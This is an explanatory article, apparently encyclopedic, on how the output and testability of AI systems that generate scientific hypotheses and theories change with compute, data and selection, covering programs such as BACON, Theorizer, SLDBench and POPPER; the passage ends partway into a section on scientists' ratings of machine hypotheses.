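# Returns to scale in AI systems that generate testable scientific theories

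## What does it mean for machine-made theories to show returns to scale?

Automated scientific discovery uses computer programs to propose answers to scientific questions and sometimes to test them. Work on it began in the 1960s, and for decades each program covered one narrow domain and produced few results. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have sharply increased the number of results. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, Theorizer, that produced 2,856 theories using 13,744 research papers.

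Economists use "returns to scale" to describe how a producer's output changes when its inputs grow. Returns are constant if doubling the inputs doubles the output, increasing if the output more than doubles, and diminishing if it less than doubles. Strictly, the term applies only when all inputs grow together, and the effect of increasing one input while the rest stay fixed is called marginal returns. Writers on AI use "returns to scale" for both. For machine-made theories, the inputs include computing power, data and laboratory time. The output is harder to define, because a thousand theories may contain only fifty different ideas, of which perhaps three would survive a test.

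### Hypotheses, laws and theories

A hypothesis is a proposed answer to a scientific question that observation could support or contradict. A law states, in words or as an equation, how quantities or conditions are generally related and the scope in which that relation should hold. A theory combines one or more laws with an explanation that connects them and yields predictions. NCSE's *Definitions of Fact, Theory, and Law in Scientific Work*, a glossary from a US science-education organisation, reserves the word "theory" for explanations that are well substantiated. By that standard, most machine-made theories are only candidates because nobody has tested them yet.

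Planetary motion is the usual example. Johannes Kepler's guess in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses was a hypothesis. His third law is that the ratio d³/p² is the same for every planet, where d is the planet's mean distance from the Sun and p is the time it takes to complete an orbit. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth and takes 11.86 years to go round, and 5.2 cubed and 11.86 squared both come to about 141. The law does not explain why they match. *A framework for empirical discovery* (Langley and Nordhausen, 1986) distinguishes laws, which summarise data, from theories, which explain phenomena that are often laws themselves.

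Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation provides such an explanation. It posits a force towards the Sun that weakens with the square of the distance, and Kepler's third law follows mathematically from that force. The theory also says that the planets attract one another, so they must stray a little from Kepler's ellipses. In Newton's words, they "neither move exactly in ellipses nor revolve twice in the same orbit". Kepler's rules were not yet universally accepted when Newton explained them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, around 1680 they were one of seven methods of comparable accuracy for calculating orbits, and their predictions could miss by a quarter of the Moon's width. Newton's success in accounting for the departures from Kepler finally ended opposition to his theory in the eighteenth century. The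 theory required those departures and astronomers could look for them, which is the core of what makes a theory testable.

### From BACON to language models

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, starts the history with DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. BACON, which *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) dates to 1978, looked for laws in tables of numbers. It multiplied and divided the columns, checked whether any result stayed constant, and built further combinations from those results. Given the planets' distances (d) and periods (p), it found that d³/p² is constant. Langley, in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, reported that a later version also rediscovered forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law.

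People had done much of BACON's work beforehand. *Prediction and Inference* (2024) points out that BACON was given distance (d) and period (p), whereas Kepler had only lists of planetary positions as seen from the Earth and had to guess that these were the two quantities to relate. A faster computer would have searched BACON's combinations sooner but would not have supplied the variables.

Later equation-finding programs widened the search. Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, lists LaGrange (1995), which found differential equations in measurements taken over time, and Eureqa (2009), which searched for equations by a process modelled on evolution. Eureqa's makers, Schmidt and Lipson, also recovered conservation laws from motion-tracking data. All of these are laws in the sense above. Some recent programs take a step towards theory by adding automated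 reasoning. In *AI Descartes* (2021), one component proposes formulas that fit the data and another tests them against background theory. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* (2025) describes AI Noether, a program that reasons backwards from a law to a missing assumption. People supplied Kepler's third law and four of the five assumptions needed to derive it for circular orbits, and the program identified the fifth, the equation for gravitational force.

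Robot scientists also ran experiments to test their hypotheses. Adam, which King and colleagues built to study yeast, represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, carried out those experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. According to *Genesis* (2024), Adam discovered the function of "locally orphan" enzymes, whose genes biologists had not identified in yeast. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for drug development and found that triclosan, a toothpaste ingredient, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites. Both systems worked in domains their designers had defined in advance.

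Language models loosened that restriction because they can take questions on almost any subject in ordinary words. The AI Scientist (2024) carried machine-learning research from an idea through computer experiments to a written paper. Co-Scientist, a group of cooperating models, generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses, and Robin also interprets laboratory data that people give it. King finds that most such systems still depend on objectives and tools that people choose, and tend to produce plausible claims with no experimental support.

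### How a language model produces a hypothesis

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) calls the process training a "predictor" and favours perplexity as the measure of progress. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally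 likely tokens.

A second stage, reinforcement learning, has the model attempt tasks and adjusts its parameters to favour attempts that score well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems among the skills this stage teaches, and notes that the usual measure of pretraining does not account for it.

To generate text, the computer picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the calculation. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can yield different hypotheses on different runs. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer. Longer chains take more computation and often give better results on hard problems, though some drift off topic or become repetitive.

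An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can use tools, see the results and choose its next step. Theorizer follows a more fixed sequence. After a user enters a question, the program retrieves up to 100 papers, and a cheap model pulls the relevant findings from each into a standard form. Another model then drafts theories from these findings and goes over each draft once more. Every law in the result comes with a statement of its scope and a list of supporting evidence. A run takes 15 to 30 minutes.

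### What goes in and what comes out

"Scale" can refer to any of six inputs:

- *Model size* is the number of parameters.
- *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.
- *Training data* is the material from which training sets the parameters. Papers that a system retrieves while working, as Theorizer does, are also data, but they leave the parameters unchanged.
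- *Inference compute*, or test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses while working on a question. Longer chains of thought raise it, and so do repeated attempts.
- *Number of agents* is how many copies work on a problem, together or in parallel.
- *Experiments* are new measurements of the world. They form a separate input because, as *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) puts it, "no amount of computational power can accelerate a chemical reaction".

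These inputs are hard to vary one at a time. A larger model usually needs more operations per token, and adding agents increases inference compute. Comparing famous runs does not help much either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two from the summer of 2026. In one, an Anthropic model coordinated about sixty agents, wrote some 31 million tokens and proved a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. In the other, about ten thousand OpenAI agents used some 130 billion tokens to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth external force. The second run used roughly four thousand times as many tokens, but it used a different model on a different problem, so the ratio does not measure returns to scale.

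Output also needs a careful definition. The simplest measure is the number of hypotheses. A stricter count excludes restatements of the same idea. Rated quality is the score that experts or another model give a hypothesis after reading it, and it can improve without the hypotheses being right more often. The number of hypotheses confirmed by testing is closest to the goal of science, but it is usually the slowest and most expensive measure to obtain.

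A system can show increasing returns on one measure of output and diminishing returns on another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program spends 100 units of computation processing the literature and then one unit on each theory it writes. A budget of 200 units produces 100 theories and a budget of 400 produces 300, so doubling the budget triples the count. If 60 of the 100 theories are distinct, and 90 of the 300, the number of distinct theories rises by only half. And if the only available laboratory can test 20 theories a year, the larger budget may not increase the number confirmed that year.

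Real systems show the same split. When Jansen and colleagues repeatedly asked a model the same question without giving it any papers to draw on, it soon produced only duplicates. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran swarms of agents on problems in optimisation and physical science, and within weeks had more drafts and proofs than they could review. More agents would have added to this backlog. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and estimated that checking the rest would take months.

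### Average and marginal returns

The average return is total output divided by total input. The marginal return is the extra output gained from one more unit of input. Anyone deciding whether to add more input needs to know the marginal return, which can be low even when the average is high.

Researchers often describe the relation between input and output with a power law, y = kx^b, where x is the input, y is the output, k is a constant that sets the overall level, and b is the exponent that sets the returns. The average return is kx^(b−1), and the marginal return is b times that. If b = 1, both stay constant, and four times the compute gives four times the output. If b = 0.5, four times the compute gives only twice the output. An exponent above 1 would mean increasing returns.

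The table shows three hypothetical systems that start at the same value. The last column uses a saturating curve, y = 25x/(x + 150), which approaches 25 but never reaches it.

| Units of compute | Hypotheses, b = 1 | Hypotheses, b = 0.5 | Hypotheses, saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 18 |
| 1,600 | 160 | 40 | 23 |
| 6,400 | 640 | 80 | 24 |

In the column for b = 0.5, output never stops rising, but returns diminish throughout: the first 100 units produce ten hypotheses, and the next 300 produce only ten more. Saturation is a stronger condition than diminishing returns because it means output has a ceiling at any budget. A power law with b = 0.5 has no ceiling and will pass any target if the budget is large enough. Over a short range the two give similar results (20 against 18 hypotheses at 400 units), so researchers with noisy data could easily mistake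 one for the other.

*NOVA* (2026), a mathematical treatment of discovery by AI, models the compute needed for the next discovery as growing in proportion to D^(α−1), where D is the number of discoveries already made and α corresponds to 1/b. With α = 2, the hundredth discovery takes about ten times as much compute as the tenth. Discovery can still speed up if the supply of compute grows fast enough. For example, with α = 2 and compute that doubles every year, the total number of discoveries grows by about 41% a year.

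Charts of AI progress can hide diminishing returns, because on many of them each step along the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase in compute. A straight line on such a chart means that each step brings the same gain, so each unit of compute yields a tenth as much as it did in the step before. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam questions. On that curve, a further tenfold increase in compute eventually adds only one or two percentage points. The curve flattens partly because scores can't exceed 100%, and the flattening doesn't establish a limit on what the models can discover.

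When progress is plotted against time, the slope is not a return to any single input, because compute, data and training methods can all change between one model and the next. A better method can lower error even with the same compute and data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error of OpenAI's models, on a fixed sample of code kept out of training, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as evidence that pretraining still improves models. That is a fair reading of progress over time, but the data measure prediction of code rather than the number of confirmed theories.

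Few studies have directly measured how discovery grows with compute, and they disagree about the shape of the curve. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) finds a saturating power law for programs that search for equations in three toy systems, and contrasts it with a 2025 report by Liu and colleagues that discoveries of new neural-network designs grew in direct proportion to compute. Even among the toy systems, a curve fitted to one did not fit the others. An exponent is therefore specific to the system, the kind of problem, and the output being counted.

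## How can one tell whether a generated theory is testable?

A theory is testable if some observation that people could actually make would count against it. In *Science*, a lecture on how science differs from pseudo-science, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) said that every good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and that the more it forbids, the better it is. He had started towards this view in Vienna in 1919, where followers of the psychologists Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler seemed able to explain any behaviour. In his example, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another man dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory attributes both acts to feelings of inferiority, which made the first man need to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the Sun bends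 passing starlight, which photographs of the 1919 solar eclipse could have contradicted by showing no bending.

In philosophy, a theory's *empirical content* is the set of observations it rules out. The claim that all planets move in circles has more content than the claim that they all move in ellipses. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so any orbit that refutes the ellipse claim also refutes the circle claim, while a slightly stretched orbit refutes only the circle claim. The circle claim is also less likely to be true before anyone looks, because it can go wrong in more ways. In general, if claim A implies claim B, A cannot be more probable than B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper concluded that science should prefer improbable theories, since they have more content and allow harder tests. Such a theory can still be false, as the circle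 claim is.

One theory has strictly more content than another only when it rules out everything the other does, and more. "All planets move in circles" is more precise than "all bodies in closed orbits move in ellipses", but it covers fewer bodies, so neither has strictly more content. Nobody has a single scale that ranks all theories this way, so researchers who want to score thousands of machine-made theories have to use substitutes, such as ratings for specificity or the share of predictions that later results support.

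The easiest way to protect a theory from refutation is to word it vaguely. A study in which feedback failed would not refute "Feedback may improve learning in some settings", because the failure could be counted as one more exception. "Pupils who get written comments within a day score higher on the next test than pupils who get only a mark" would be contradicted if the first group scored no higher, and a school could check this within weeks.

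### Testing a theory together with its assumptions

Even a precise theory can't be tested on its own, because deriving a prediction from it requires other assumptions. To derive the path of Uranus from Newton's law of gravitation, an astronomer also has to assume how many planets there are, how heavy they are and how telescopes work. If Uranus isn't where the astronomer predicted, any of these assumptions could be wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who made the point about physics in the early twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who later extended it to all knowledge.

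A failed prediction does not by itself show whether the theory or an assumption used with it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with Uranus, which strayed from its predicted path. Astronomers kept Newton's theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets and calculated where an eighth would have to be. This led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they postulated a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun. But Vulcan did not exist. The fault lay in Newton's theory, and Einstein's eventually accounted for the orbit.

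Popper accepted that people can always rescue a theory by adding an assumption, but held that a rescue made only for that purpose lowers the theory's scientific standing. He argued that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", meaning that people should agree before the test on which result would refute the theory. They can fix their auxiliary assumptions at the same time. The proposal of an extra planet, Neptune, does well by this standard because it came with a calculated position, and finding no planet there would have counted against it.

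The remedy is only partial, because it does not show whether the theory or one of its assumptions is at fault. It does settle when the combination has failed, and it keeps the proposer from changing the terms afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper answered that repeated tests usually show where the fault lies. He also allowed that one conflicting observation is never enough in practice to refute a theory, because the observation itself may be wrong.

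Refutation criteria take almost no effort to obtain from a language model, because the program can require them along with the hypothesis. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) does this with a six-field form. A model reads four related papers and writes down a gap it finds in them, a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that would test it, the deciding measurement, the result that would support the hypothesis, and the result that would refute it. One set of papers concerned answering questions about long documents. One paper in the set reported that models invent fewer facts if they first retrieve the relevant passages and then reason over them, while another held that retrieving more text is enough. To complete the form, the model has to specify the comparison that would test these views against each other and the result that would refute its own hypothesis.

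Wang and colleagues collected 800 proposal forms completed by four models, and another model compared them in 1,200 pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. They left 250 pairs out of the ranking because the verdict depended on the order or included a tie. Falsifiability hardly separated the models. In an audit of 180 judgments, the judge model preferred one proposal over the other on falsifiability in only 33, and falsifiability alone decided one. The judge could detect differences in falsifiability, since it preferred the intact version in all 40 comparisons with proposals that the researchers had deliberately made less falsifiable. It seems that all four models could state a refuting result when a form asked for one, and that they differed more in whether the proposed experiment was small and feasible. If so, these models already meet a pass-or-fail standard of testability, and such a standard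 cannot measure any gain from further scale. Nobody ran the experiments, so the scores do not show whether the hypotheses are true.

### How Theorizer builds a theory

Theorizer, which writes theories from research papers, instead has a model derive the criteria from each finished law, before anyone consults the papers used to test it. The way the program writes a law therefore determines how much there is to test. Jansen and colleagues describe this writing process in four steps.

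1. *Retrieval.* If the first search finds fewer than 100 papers that are free to read, the program follows their references and adds the most relevant ones.
2. *Extraction.* GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, designs a new form for each question. For a question about memory in language models, it might ask for the kind of memory, the task, and the scores with and without it. The cheaper GPT-5-mini fills in the forms.
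3. *Synthesis.* GPT-4.1 drafts the theories. If the completed forms are too long for it to take in at once, the program leaves out some of the evidence at random.
4. *Self-revision.* The same model checks that each theory is consistent and specific and credits its evidence correctly. It also labels each law for novelty, and the researchers discarded those it labelled as existing or closely related to existing work.

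Each law thus forms a triple with its scope and its evidence. One real theory is about tutoring software built on language models. Its law is that several simulated characters, such as a teacher and classmates, engage and motivate students more than a single character does. The scope covers schools and universities. The evidence includes a study in which removing the simulated classmates reduced how much students said by 26.5% in one case and 45.2% in another.

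The scope matters as much as the law because it determines which observations would not count as tests of the law. The scope in this example includes two exceptions: simulated company "may have less impact" on learning in tasks that centre on assessment, and it may not motivate students with social anxiety. An exception adds a prediction if it specifies both the conditions and what happens under them, but if it specifies only what "may" happen, the law can be defended whatever the result under those conditions.

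Jansen and colleagues want a theory to have five qualities: *specificity* (it makes specific, testable claims), *empirical support* (it agrees with existing evidence), *predictive accuracy* (it holds up against future results), *novelty* (it goes beyond what earlier papers state) and *plausibility* (it has a sensible mechanism or rationale). A judge model could rate four of these directly on a scale from 1 to 10, but predictive accuracy had to be checked against later papers. The researchers told the program to aim for either accuracy or novelty, and ran it either with retrieved papers or from the model's memory alone. When it worked from memory, the novelty-focused laws scored higher than the accuracy-focused ones for specificity (7.9 against 5.3) but lower for plausibility (5.0 against 7.1). One would expect this trade-off if bolder claims are less probable, although a specificity rating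 is only a rough measure of a law's content.

### From a law to precision and recall

To test a law, a model first writes roughly five predictions that should hold if the law is true. For each prediction, it also lists the measurable signals that would reveal it, the comparison a paper must report to count as a test, and what would support or contradict it. The required comparison excludes papers that merely discuss the same subject.

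Take an invented law: in dry summers, tomato plants watered at dawn bear more fruit than plants that get the same amount of water at noon. Its scope is open fields. The first prediction would look like this:

- *Prediction:* plants watered at dawn produce a heavier crop over the season.
- *Signals:* kilograms per plant or tonnes per hectare.
- *Required comparison:* yields for both watering times, with the same variety and the same total amount of water.
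- *Support:* a heavier crop from dawn watering. *Contradiction:* an equal or lighter one.

Suppose the model writes three more predictions and a search finds twelve later papers. For each prediction, a judge model sorts each of the papers into one of three groups.

| Prediction | Support | Contradict | No evidence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier crop | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Moister soil at sunset | 1 | 0 | 11 | 1.00 |
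| No advantage under shade nets | 0 | 0 | 12 | none |
| Fewer split fruit | 0 | 0 | 12 | none |

*Predictive precision* is the number of papers that support a prediction divided by the number that support or contradict it. For the heavier crop, it is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. The law's precision is the average over its predictions that have some evidence, here (0.75 + 1.00)/2 ≈ 0.88. The single paper on soil moisture counts as much in this average as the eight papers on yield. Pooling all nine results would give 7/9, or 0.78.

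*Predictive recall* is the share of laws that at least one later result bears on. The tomato law is one of these. If the program had written ten laws and later papers bore on four of them, recall would be 40%, and the other six would not count toward precision. Jansen and colleagues also compute recall for single predictions, which in the tomato example is two out of four, or 50%. Recall can be low because a law is too vague to check or because nobody happened to run the experiment, so it depends on the scientists as well as the program.

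### What later papers revealed about Theorizer's laws

For the backtest, Jansen and colleagues derived 100 questions from 50 AI conference papers. GPT-4.1's training data reportedly ended in June 2024, and any papers Theorizer retrieved ran up to June 2025. The test set was 4,554 papers from July to December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 16,713 comparisons, each between a law and a paper.

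| | Accuracy-focused, from memory | Accuracy-focused, with papers | Novelty-focused, from memory | Novelty-focused, with papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive precision | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Laws with at least one relevant later paper | 45% | 51% | 4% | 16% |
| Predictions with at least one relevant later paper | 20% | 24% | 1% | 6% |
| Number of laws with a relevant paper | 515 | 467 | 34 | 121 |

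Access to papers made little difference to precision when the aim was accuracy but nearly doubled it when the aim was novelty. The second comparison is less reliable than it looks because the 0.34 figure is based on only 34 laws, with an average of 1.4 relevant papers each. The runs with papers also drew on a year of research that was missing from the model's memory, so some of the gain may come from having more recent information.

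The contrast between the two aims fits the trade-off between content and probability. Laws written for novelty had more content, and later results supported a smaller share of their predictions. A precision of 0.90 does not indicate better science than 0.61, because a program that restated textbook findings would score close to 1. Popper held that a confirmation should count only if people would have expected something else without the theory, and predictive precision does not measure what they expected. GPT-4.1's own estimates of how likely the accuracy-focused laws were to be true averaged 79% to 83%, which suggests that those laws ran little risk of being wrong. Its estimates for the novelty-focused laws were 67% to 76%, far above the 34% and 61% that the later papers supported.

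Low recall leaves most of the novel laws undecided. Later studies provided evidence on only 16 of every 100 novelty-focused laws written with papers. If precision is treated roughly as the share of tested laws that hold, about ten of those 16 held. The other 84 could all be true or all be false, so the true share of laws that hold is between 10% and 94%. For accuracy-focused laws with papers, the same calculation gives a range of 46% to 95%. Counting supported laws would favour the accuracy-focused setting by more than four to one, but much of that lead reflects what researchers chose to study in six months of 2025.

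Published papers also lean towards positive results. Suppose ten teams test a prediction and it fails for five of them. If all five successes are published but only one of the failures is, the measured precision is 5/6, or 0.83, even though the prediction held only half the time. The schema is especially exposed to this bias because it often counts "no effect" as a contradiction, and researchers most often leave findings of no effect unpublished. The bias probably raises all four precision figures, but it could explain the gap between them only if it were much weaker for novel topics.

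For the tutoring law, the judge searched 14 later papers and found evidence on two of the five predictions, both in the same paper. One prediction was that a greater variety of characters raises engagement or the sense of company, and the schema required a paper to measure one of those. The paper instead varied the number of characters and measured the highest level of thinking that students reached, but the judge accepted it anyway. The judge also accepted the experiment as support for the prediction that too many characters make learning less efficient, because results levelled off above four characters and fell above six. Both predictions passed, and the law received a precision of 1.0. But the law didn't specify how many characters are too many, so almost any curve would have fit it. One example can't establish how often such errors occur, but it shows that the judge can accept a loose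 match even when the schema is careful.

Checking a law costs more than writing one. Jansen and colleagues estimate that using papers to generate a theory, which typically contains one or two laws, costs about $0.26 in model fees, and that backtesting a single law costs $0.39. New experiments would be a stronger test, but each can take months and cost thousands of dollars.

### Backtesting research questions

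The same method can also apply one step earlier, to the questions a program proposes. Mao (2026), in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, collected papers published no later than 2020 on the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system and had a model extract their main claims. The program looked for pairs of claims in tension, and a human reviewer classified each tension. Only one of the 16 pairs reviewed was a real contradiction. A language model then phrased questions based on these tensions and on conclusions that rested on a single dataset, and the reviewer edited them down to ten.

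A judge model compared the ten questions with 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026 and classified two as answered by later research, seven as partly addressed, and one as posed but still open. The most telling question was whether the unusually low amount of water reported in 2017 for the atmosphere of the planet HD 209458 b was real or came from the method of analysis. Reanalyses published by 2025 found a normal amount.

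The score of ten out of ten is less impressive than it sounds. Mao points out that the planets were popular targets and that the searches for later papers used their names, which guaranteed some coverage. There was also no comparison with questions from another source, such as the "future work" sections of review articles. Hindsight is another problem, because the 2020 cutoff applied to the papers but not to what the language model or the human editor knew. A model in use in 2026 has very probably learned from later papers. One of the ten questions, which the editor had reworded for the backtest, was whether observations by the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, had confirmed predictions made before the launch.

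This kind of backtest can show that a program identifies issues that scientists later care about. It cannot measure testability in the strict sense, because a question does not rule out any possible observation. The HD 209458 b case comes closest, because the program flagged a specific published conclusion as doubtful and later work overturned it.

### Predicting beyond the measured range

A law stated as an equation allows a harder test, because it yields a number for conditions its author has not seen. Scaling laws, for example, are equations that predict how well an AI model will perform from quantities such as its size and the amount of its training data. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind, SLDBench, built from more than 5,000 published experiments. A program receives the results of smaller experiments, proposes an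 equation and has to predict the results of larger ones.

The score is R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)²/Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is a hidden result, ŷ is the law's prediction and ȳ is the average of the hidden results. A law scores 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if they are only as accurate as always guessing the average, and below 0 if they are worse than that.

Predicting the larger experiments is a severe test because rival equations often agree on the small ones. The square-root law and the saturating curve tabulated earlier nearly coincide at 400 units of compute but are far apart at 6,400. Lin and colleagues also built SLDAgent, a program modelled on evolution that improves an equation and its fitted constants together. On all seven of their tasks, its equations predicted the hidden results more accurately than the established equations devised by people.

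*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder. It used 30 problems on which a standard power law scored no more than 0.8, and tested eight agents built on recent models. When the agents received all the results from the smaller experiments at once, their median scores were 0.72 to 0.75. In a second version, each agent saw only a list of the experiments and the compute each had used. It had to choose which results to see, and was charged that compute for each one. The medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. Agents that chose to see every result did about as well as agents that were given them all, so the drop came from the choice of experiments.

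One agent's failure is a small example of the Duhem–Quine problem. The agent had to predict errors in labelling the parts of images for 22 groups of models. It obtained eight results in each of four groups to learn the shape of the curve, but only two small-scale results in each of 14 others. It then assumed that every group had the same exponent. It scored −10.8, and those 14 groups accounted for 96% of the error. A few larger experiments in them could have tested the assumption.

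This method scores a law directly against measurements, without a judge model, and a numerical prediction far outside the known range is about as risky as a prediction can be. The method has a narrow field of use because it needs both laws that give numbers and measurements that the researchers can hold back. It also cannot test the explanation behind a law, since two theories that imply the same equation would score the same.

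### Repeated tests with a limit on false alarms

Most hypotheses in biology or sociology are stated in words rather than equations. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system for testing such hypotheses. One agent takes a claim, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein that immune cells use as a signal), and proposes a measurable consequence. A relevance checker, also a language model, discards proposals that do not follow closely enough from the claim. A second agent then writes and runs code to test the consequence on existing data.

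Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. When a system runs many tests, some will look convincing by luck. With five independent tests, each with a threshold of 0.1, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. POPPER avoids this problem by converting every p-value into an e-value, e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5/√p, so small p-values give large e-values.

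An e-value works like the payout on a fair bet. If there is no real effect, a stake of one unit returns one unit on average, however the gambler picks the next bet. POPPER multiplies the e-values together, as if the gambler staked all the winnings each time. A gambler who plays only fair bets has at most a one in ten chance of ever turning one unit into ten. POPPER therefore accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 10, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10% no matter when testing stops. In general, the threshold is 1/α, where α is the highest false-alarm rate the user will tolerate.

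The ZAP70 example included four tests. The table uses the published p-values and κ = 0.5. The third test produced no result, and the published total implies that the system counted it as p = 1.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity rise and fall with theirs across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
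| Do inherited variants that change its activity also change theirs? | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants in the gene go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The guarantee holds only under three conditions. The decision to stop must depend only on data already seen. Each test must be valid given the earlier ones, so the agent that designs the tests sees a dataset's column names but not its contents. And every consequence tested must follow from the hypothesis and must also fail if the hypothesis is false, for example if ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2. This last condition depends on Duhem's auxiliary assumptions, because a rare variant could be associated with an immune trait for reasons unrelated to interleukin-2.

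Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's false-alarm rate by shuffling the columns of real datasets, which destroys any true relation. With α at 0.1, the rates were 0.103, 0.082 and 0.085 on three collections of hypotheses. Without the relevance checker, they rose to 0.34 and 0.30 on the two collections about genes. POPPER detected 58% to 64% of the hypotheses that the researchers took to be true, and it detected more when it could run more tests. Nine computational biologists who worked on some of the same hypotheses had similar error and detection rates, though the sample was small. POPPER was 9.7 times faster. Its reliability also depends on the language model it uses, and with Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, the false-alarm rate on one of the gene collections was 0.78.

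Shuffled data are an easy test because they contain no hidden common causes. In real data, two genes can rise and fall together because a third controls both. The measured rates therefore indicate how often the system mistakes noise for an effect, but not how often it mistakes one real relation for another.

POPPER's method is also weaker than the falsification its name suggests. It tries to refute the null hypothesis, for instance that ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2, and counts each success as evidence for the original hypothesis. An association of any size counts if it is clear enough, so the original hypothesis rules out very little. POPPER has no verdict for "refuted" and labels a hypothesis "unvalidated" if the product never reaches the threshold.

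## How well do model judges and scientists pick out the good hypotheses?

Hypotheses are easier to write than to test, so someone has to choose a few to test. Generating more candidates helps only if the better ones are chosen. The cheapest option is to have a model judge them. Co-Scientist, for instance, ranks its own hypotheses by Elo ratings computed from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. Scientists can also choose, but their time costs far more.

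### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a program writes a batch of hypotheses, a judge scores each one, and a laboratory tests the one with the highest score. The expected quality of that hypothesis depends on r, the correlation between the judge's score and true quality. A judge with an r of 1 ranks the batch perfectly, and one with an r of 0 does no better than picking at random. If score and quality are jointly normal, each follows a bell curve, and average quality rises in a straight line with the score. A hypothesis with a score of j then has an expected quality of r × j, where score and quality are measured in standard deviations from the average candidate.

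| Candidates | Expected top score (also the true gain if r = 1) | True gain if r = 0.70 | True gain if r = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 1.13 |

The last column uses r = 0.35, the highest correlation between judge models and scientists that *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports. Returns diminish even with a perfect judge: the first ten candidates add 1.54, and the next 990 add only 1.70. With r = 0.35, the top-scoring hypothesis out of 1,000 is on average slightly worse than the one a perfect judge would pick out of five, and it has about a one in nine chance of being worse than the average candidate. Doubling the correlation improves the selected hypothesis about as much as going from ten candidates to 1,000.

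The assumption of normality matters most at the extremes. If a few hypotheses are worth far more than the rest, the gain from a large batch could be larger than the estimate in the table. It could also be smaller, because a larger batch contains more hypotheses that happen to suit the judge's biases and more false ones that could pass a test by luck.

### What scientists thought of machine hypotheses

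Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the scientific puzzle, the background and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers discarded any background too similar to those hypotheses and gave the rest to 26 language models, each of which proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. The authors then received five machine hypotheses about their paper and rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. This produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

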